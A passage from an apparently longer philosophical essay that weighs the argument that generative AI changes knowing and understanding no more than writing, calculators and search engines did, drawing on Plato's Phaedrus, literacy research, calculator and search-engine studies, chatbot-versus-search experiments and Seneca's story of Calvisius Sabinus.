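Digesting proofs may not stay a human job either. Cohn wrote in September that AI models were much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. But Moshkovitz needed Astra's help to read the Unique Games paper, Tao discussed the Jacobian map with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations, and the shortest-route paper acknowledges Astra's help with drafting and exposition. Once a model can write an exposition as clear as Tao's, a clear exposition will be no better evidence of its author's understanding than a good essay is of a pupil's. A department that wanted to reward understanding would then have to judge it by something like the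 three hours Moshkovitz spent presenting in person.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, thinks mathematicians should have faced this before AI forced them to. He agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding. But departments count papers and citations, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thinks twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to ask their own institutions to change.

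## The objection that writing, calculators and search did the same

Doğan thinks AI only exposed a problem that mathematicians already had. The continuity objection makes a similar point about everybody: generative AI changes no more about knowing and understanding than writing, calculators and search engines did. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, a short article from 2025, connects today's fears about AI and memory with the fears about writing that Plato reported. As an argument, the objection looks like this:

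1. Writing, calculators and search engines each drew the complaint that people who relied on them would know and understand less.
2. What it means to know and understand stayed the same each time.
3. Generative AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. So what it means to know and understand will stay the same this time too.

The objection is a generalization from three cases, so its conclusion is likely at best. It can hold even if the complaints about those tools were right. Few people today can recite a long poem, and anyone who feared that writing would weaken memory had a point, but people can know fewer things by heart without "know" changing its meaning.

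The first premise is only roughly true, because the complaints differed. Hieronimo Squarciafico, who helped to print the Latin classics, wrote in 1477 that an abundance of books makes men less studious. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The calculator analogy* that some teachers in the 1970s worried children would be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead". When Nicholas Carr asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid, he was mainly worried that he could no longer concentrate on a long book. These worries are about diligence, skill and attention, whereas Plato worried that people would *seem* to understand what they don't. That worry hardly came up with calculators, because using one doesn't make a person look like a mathematician.

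### Two complaints in the Phaedrus

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who has invented letters and promises King Thamus that they will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the inventor of a thing isn't the best judge of whether it will help its users. He says people who trust written marks will stop practising their memories, so Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". Pupils will read many things without instruction and get "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

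Socrates then adds his own complaint, that a text cannot answer questions. He compares it to a painting, whose figures look alive but "preserve a solemn silence" if you ask them something. A text repeats the same words to everyone, whether they understand the subject or have no interest in it, and it needs its author's help when someone attacks it unfairly. Socrates prefers the words of a person who knows, planted in a learner who can then defend them. He compares writing to seedlings that a sensible farmer might grow in a pot for a festival and enjoy seeing come up in eight days. Teaching is like the farmer's real crop, which he sows in proper ground and harvests after eight months.

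Most of Socrates' complaint that writing is silent when questioned does not apply to a chatbot, because it answers follow-up questions and fits its explanation to the person asking. It also replies to attacks on what it wrote, although there is no author to defend the text.

This makes the complaint about the appearance of wisdom more serious. Texts can't answer questions, which was a nuisance to readers but helped other people find out who had understood. A pupil in Athens who had read a lot without instruction would give himself away when questioned, because his scrolls couldn't help him. Ana in version D can keep up the appearance even under questioning, as long as the chatbot is open.

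Thamus's remark about reminding also fits chatbots badly. A reminder only works for someone who has already learned the thing, as Otto had when he wrote the museum's address in his notebook, but Ana can get things from a chatbot that she never knew.

Phaedrus objects that Socrates finds it easy to make up Egyptian stories. Socrates answers that people in the old days were content to listen to an oak at the shrine of Dodona, as long as it spoke the truth, and that Phaedrus shouldn't care so much who the speaker is. So the classic complaint about writing appears within a few pages of a defence of learning from something that isn't a person. Socrates would presumably let Ana believe the chatbot about the tilt, and object only if she took that belief for wisdom.

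In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Andy Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems out of non-biological parts. His view suggests that Thamus should have asked what pupils can do with their books, not only what they can do unaided. By that measure writing was an enormous gain. This reply works well for memory, since a library holds more than anyone can memorise. It works less well for Thamus's worry that pupils will only appear wise, because a person who can't tell good answers from bad ones adds little to the books or the chatbot.

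Writing also replaced one kind of mental work with another. *Re-sourcing the Mind*, a newsletter essay by Michael Sacasas that discusses the *Phaedrus* alongside LLMs, mainly argues that the work of putting something into words produces thoughts the writer didn't have before. Sacasas says he meant the essay itself to be short, but it grew as he wrote it. Someone who stopped memorising speeches and began writing them still had to find the words, but a person who has a chatbot write the speech can skip both memorising it and finding the words.

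### Whether writing left knowledge as it was

The second premise, that the concepts survived unchanged, can be disputed in the case of writing. In *Preface to Plato* (1963), the classicist Eric Havelock argued that the early Greeks kept their law, customs and practical know-how in poems such as Homer's, and learned them by performing them. A performer had to lose himself in the anger of Achilles to remember the lines, which made it hard to step back and ask what anger or justice is. Readers could stop, go back, compare two statements and ask for a definition. Havelock thought this was how the Greeks came to see knowledge as something a person can stand back from and give reasons for. He read Plato's attack on the poets in the *Republic* as an attack on the old way of teaching.

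Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, wrote in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that in a culture without writing, you know what you can recall, because there is nowhere to look things up. He also noted that Plato had made the same complaints about writing that people were then making about computers, and that Plato had made them in writing.

If Havelock and Ong are right, writing changed what people had to be able to do to count as knowing something, as well as how much they knew. They no longer had to be able to recite it, so a lawyer today can know tax law well and still look up the sections. Being able to give reasons became important. A new kind of requirement suggests a new concept, as it did when astronomers began to ask whether a planet had cleared its orbit. If writing did change the concept of knowing, then comparing AI to writing undermines the objection, because AI may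 well change the concept too.

Askitas, a labour economist, accepts something like this objection in *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (2025). He treats LLMs as the latest step in a long history in which people handed first digestion, then muscle, then thought to technology. He thinks such outsourcing, whether to writing or to calculators, has transformed "what it means to learn, to signal competence" and even to think. He doesn't separate what these words mean from what counts as evidence that they apply, and a change in how people signal competence is a change in the evidence. But he shows that someone can see LLMs as a continuation of earlier tools and still think that such tools change what it means to learn or think.

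The evidence for Havelock's story is indirect, because he had to rely on written texts to infer how people thought before writing. The historian G. E. R. Lloyd traced the Greek taste for proof largely to the law courts and assemblies, where citizens were used to attacking each other's arguments. Egyptians and Mesopotamians had been writing for well over two thousand years by Plato's time without arriving at the same ideas, though Havelock thought this was because their scripts were much harder to read than the Greek alphabet.

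Ong also relied on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that a place called Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. A man who couldn't read might answer that he had once seen a black bear and couldn't speak about places he hadn't visited. Villagers with a little education tended to say "white". But besides learning to read, they had usually spent time in classrooms and worked on the new collective farms, so Luria couldn't tell what reading had contributed.

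In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, who had invented their own script in the nineteenth century. Vai men learned it from friends and relatives, not at school, and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai could read Arabic from studying the Quran, some had learned English at school, and many couldn't read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling by comparing unschooled people who could read with unschooled neighbours who couldn't.

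*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that people who read only the Vai script did little better than non-readers at sorting objects and solving logic problems like Luria's. Schooling in English did help, mostly with explaining answers. Each script helped with tasks close to its everyday use. People who wrote letters in Vai gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who didn't know it, and people who had memorised the Quran were better at recalling a growing list of words in order.

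Scribner and Cole's study of the Vai is strong evidence that learning to read does not, by itself, change how a person reasons. It is weaker evidence against Havelock, who was writing about what happened to a whole culture that began to keep its knowledge in books. The Vai didn't keep their law, science or schooling in their script. The study also measured what individuals could do, whereas a change in what people count as knowledge could take centuries and might not show up in anyone's test score.

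Writing changed how some claims were tested. The historian Michael Clanchy described how courts in England after the Norman Conquest preferred witnesses to documents when deciding who held a piece of land, partly because charters were easy to forge. By about 1300, landholders expected to show documents. If writing also changed the concept of knowledge, it did so together with schools, courts and debate. The Vai results suggest that the script alone wouldn't have been enough.

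### Calculators

The evidence is best for calculators, because researchers began testing them soon after they reached classrooms. Voinea and colleagues draw on four meta-analyses and find that calculators generally maintained or slightly improved pupils' mathematics. Gains were largest when teachers built lessons around the device and pupils could also use it in the test. Pupils who practised with calculators but took the test without them showed little gain and no loss.

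The Turkish pupils also took a test without their tool. Like the calculator pupils, those whose chatbot gave hints scored about the same as pupils who had practised without the tool. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored worse. So an ordinary chatbot did harm in a situation where calculators usually hadn't.

Voinea and colleagues give a good explanation of how LLMs differ from calculators. A pupil using a calculator has to decide what to type in and then work out what the result means. To split a restaurant bill, for example, someone has to see that the problem calls for adding and then dividing, and the calculator does only the arithmetic. An LLM can frame the problem, solve it and interpret the answer, so a pupil can leave all three steps to it.

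The difference depends on what the lesson is about, though. If a nine-year-old is learning long division, a calculator does the entire task for her. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found mostly good results, except that sustained use in fourth grade seemed to hold back basic skills. American children learn to multiply and divide on paper at around that age. A calculator can therefore hold back pupils' arithmetic, as a chatbot held back the Turkish pupils' mathematics. But it has little effect on most other lessons, while a chatbot can do the set task in almost any of them.

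Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, grants that calculators may have weakened people's mental arithmetic. But she argues that society's collective understanding of arithmetic survived because calculators follow transparent, precise rules that anyone can look up. She contrasts them with LLMs, which have opaque sources and produce plausible text that is sometimes wildly inaccurate. For example, she thinks an LLM asked about Lord's paradox might say something different each time, partly on the basis of evidence that doesn't exist.

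Her claim about transparency is true of the rules of addition, but hardly anyone who presses the sine key could say how the calculator gets its answer. People can still understand trigonometry, because teachers and textbooks explain it. Similarly, nobody can trace how a chatbot arrived at its sentence about the Earth's tilt, but any school textbook explains how the tilt causes the seasons. Since the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have had results that nobody could follow line by line, and they still understand the rest of their subject. A society needs somebody who understands the subject, even if nobody understands the device. Cruz's worry applies better to topics on which a chatbot's answer is the only explanation most people will ever see.

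Variable output isn't a fault in itself. A good teacher explains the seasons in slightly different words each time. Consistent output can also be wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip made the same small errors every time it did certain divisions. He caught them because another machine gave different results. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question three times and gets three different dates learns that she shouldn't trust any of them. With its randomness switched off, the chatbot would have given her the same date each time, and she would not have seen the problem.

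When a chatbot's answers about Lord's paradox vary, it may partly be passing on a real disagreement. In 1967 the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a university that wants to know whether its canteen food affects men and women differently. The average weight of each sex is the same in June as in September, so one statistician concludes that it doesn't. Another compares men and women who started the year at the same weight, finds that the men ended it heavier, and concludes that it does. Statisticians have argued ever since about which of them is right, and many now say that the two are answering different questions. But Cruz is right to complain if the chatbot makes up references to support its answers.

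The strongest part of the contrast is the difficulty of checking, which Voinea and colleagues also stress. Suppose you multiply 312 by 48 and the calculator shows 149,760. Since 300 times 50 is 15,000, you know at once that you pressed an extra key. You can't check a paragraph about why a medieval harbour silted up as quickly. But the difference depends on the subject. Lean can now check a proof far longer than anyone could read, and Ana can test an explanation of the seasons by asking whether it accounts for why Australia has summer in December.

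### What search engines did to memory and confidence

With search engines, researchers looked at two possible effects, on what people remember and on what they think they know.

*Google Effects on Memory*, by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (*Science*, 2011), reported four experiments. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would save their text later remembered less of it than those who believed it would be erased. In another, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than the statement itself. In a third, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the font colour of computer-related words, perhaps because the questions had made them think about looking things up.

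The replication record is mixed. In 2018, a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and eight failed to replicate, including the one about naming colours. The finding about saved files has held up better, but with a condition. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. Saving can also help memory, as Storm and Sean Stone had earlier found that people who saved one list of words were better at remembering the next.

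In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants look up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the Internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as the weather. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. The effect remained when both groups got the same information, and even when the searches had failed to turn up an answer. Participants who had searched also picked pictures of a more active brain to represent their own, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their heads. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh found the same inflated confidence in 2023.

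Both findings are about people's abilities and their beliefs about themselves, and neither shows a change in what "know" means. Fisher, Goddu and Keil could call the effect an illusion only because "knowing how the weather works" still meant what it did before Google. If having a search engine within reach counted as knowing, the participants would have been right about how much they knew.

### Chatbots against web search

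If the continuity objection is right, a chatbot should affect learning in roughly the way a search engine does. The largest direct test of this is *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people.

In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, put less thought and time into the advice and felt less ownership of it. The Google users wrote longer advice that varied more from person to person.

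Several of the later experiments ruled out possible explanations for the difference. In one, 1,979 people could type only a single query. Whatever they typed, everyone got the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT, and the difference remained. Another compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI Overview, so the difference can't be explained by people behaving differently on Google's site. A third used a version of ChatGPT that added live links to its summary. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, about 800 people took part, and only around one in four clicked a link.

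The researchers preregistered the experiments, committing to their methods in advance. New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025) reports that people who had used AI gave advice that referred to fewer concrete facts, and that readers were less likely to adopt it.

These results fit with those of *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), in which 91 university students researched whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Students using ChatGPT 3.5 found the work less taxing than students using Google did, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. That model is now very old, and a current one would supply better arguments, so the recommendations might improve without the students learning any more.

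"Shallower knowledge" is a strong description of what Melumad and Yun measured. Part of their evidence is people's reports of how much they had learned. Fisher, Goddu and Keil had already shown that searching the web makes people overrate what they know, so some of the gap in reported learning could be the searchers' illusion. The advice people wrote is better evidence, because the searchers put more into it. But originality is an odd measure of depth. People who search land on different pages, so their advice will vary more than that of people who all read the same summary. Variety is useful in gardening tips, but everyone who understands the seasons should give the same explanation of them.

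There is also no report of participants being asked new questions, such as what to plant if the garden gets no sun until noon. Their answers would have shown whether the chatbot users understood less or had only written less. They had little reason to write more, since their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. So the experiments show that summaries lead people to do less with what they read, and make it likely, but not certain, that they also understand less.

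What people learn depends on the reader as well as the tool. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), a 92-person comparison of books, search engines and chatbots, found that stronger learners spent more of their effort reading and relied less on searching. Such learners may go beyond a summary and understand the reasons behind it, just as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned from code an assistant had written for them.

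### Whether generative AI differs in kind

The third premise is that AI is the same kind of technology as writing, calculators and search. People who reject it usually point to four differences.

AI answers often obscure their sources, but this is a matter of degree and isn't permanent. Teachers and encyclopedias often gave no sources, and many chatbots now show links. The links don't seem to change much, since most of Melumad and Yun's participants ignored them, and the pages behind Google's summaries often didn't fully support the summaries. People using a search engine may not check who wrote a page either, but they do have to choose one.

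AI covers nearly every subject. This, too, is a matter of degree, because libraries and search engines cover as much, but the breadth still has practical consequences. A school could ban calculators from one exam and allow them in the next because they threatened only part of one subject, whereas chatbots affect every subject on the timetable.

AI also merges the steps of finding, judging and explaining. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that people have always relied on outside aids, often with good results, but argue that earlier tools left users responsible for interpreting and checking what they found. AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface. This distinguishes chatbots from search engines, and the experiment with identical facts suggests that it affects what people do with the information. But some earlier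 sources also combined these steps. For example, a pupil who asks her teacher why winters are cold gets an answer that the teacher has already found, judged and explained.

Finally, generative AI composes reasons, whereas earlier tools stored or located them. Dron (2023) argues in *The Human Nature of Generative AIs and the Technological Nature of Humanity* that this is new. He distinguishes hard technique, which a person has to perform correctly, like spelling a word, from soft technique, which leaves room for invention, like writing a story. Earlier machines took over only hard technique and left soft technique to people. Generative AI can do both because its makers trained it on the writing of hundreds of millions of people. Dron is right that this is a real difference, since a book can't compose an answer to a question its author hadn't thought of.

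People rich or lucky enough to have a clever companion could get answers composed to order long before generative AI, so the closest precedent for a chatbot may be a person and not a tool. In the first century AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about Calvisius Sabinus, a wealthy man with a terrible memory who wanted to seem learned. Sabinus bought slaves at enormous cost and had one memorize all of Homer, another Hesiod, and nine others one lyric poet each. They stood by at dinner and fed him verses to quote, and he believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. One of his guests advised him to take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he was sickly, the guest replied that he owned many healthy slaves, implying that their learning was no more his than their strength was.

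The slaves recited lines they had memorised and didn't offer new explanations, but the joke would work just as well if they had been philosophers. Nearly two thousand years before chatbots, Seneca expected his readers to see at once that Sabinus didn't know Homer. Most people today would judge Ana the same way if she only read out replies. So the third premise is false if it compares AI with calculators and search engines, but the objection survives if its defenders compare AI with Sabinus's slaves instead. That comparison is less helpful if Ana steers the chatbot, because Sabinus never asked his slaves a searching question.

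His arrangement also cost a fortune, which kept it rare, and his guests could see the slaves standing behind him. Ana pays little or nothing for hers, and a friend who reads her messages can't see where the answers come from.
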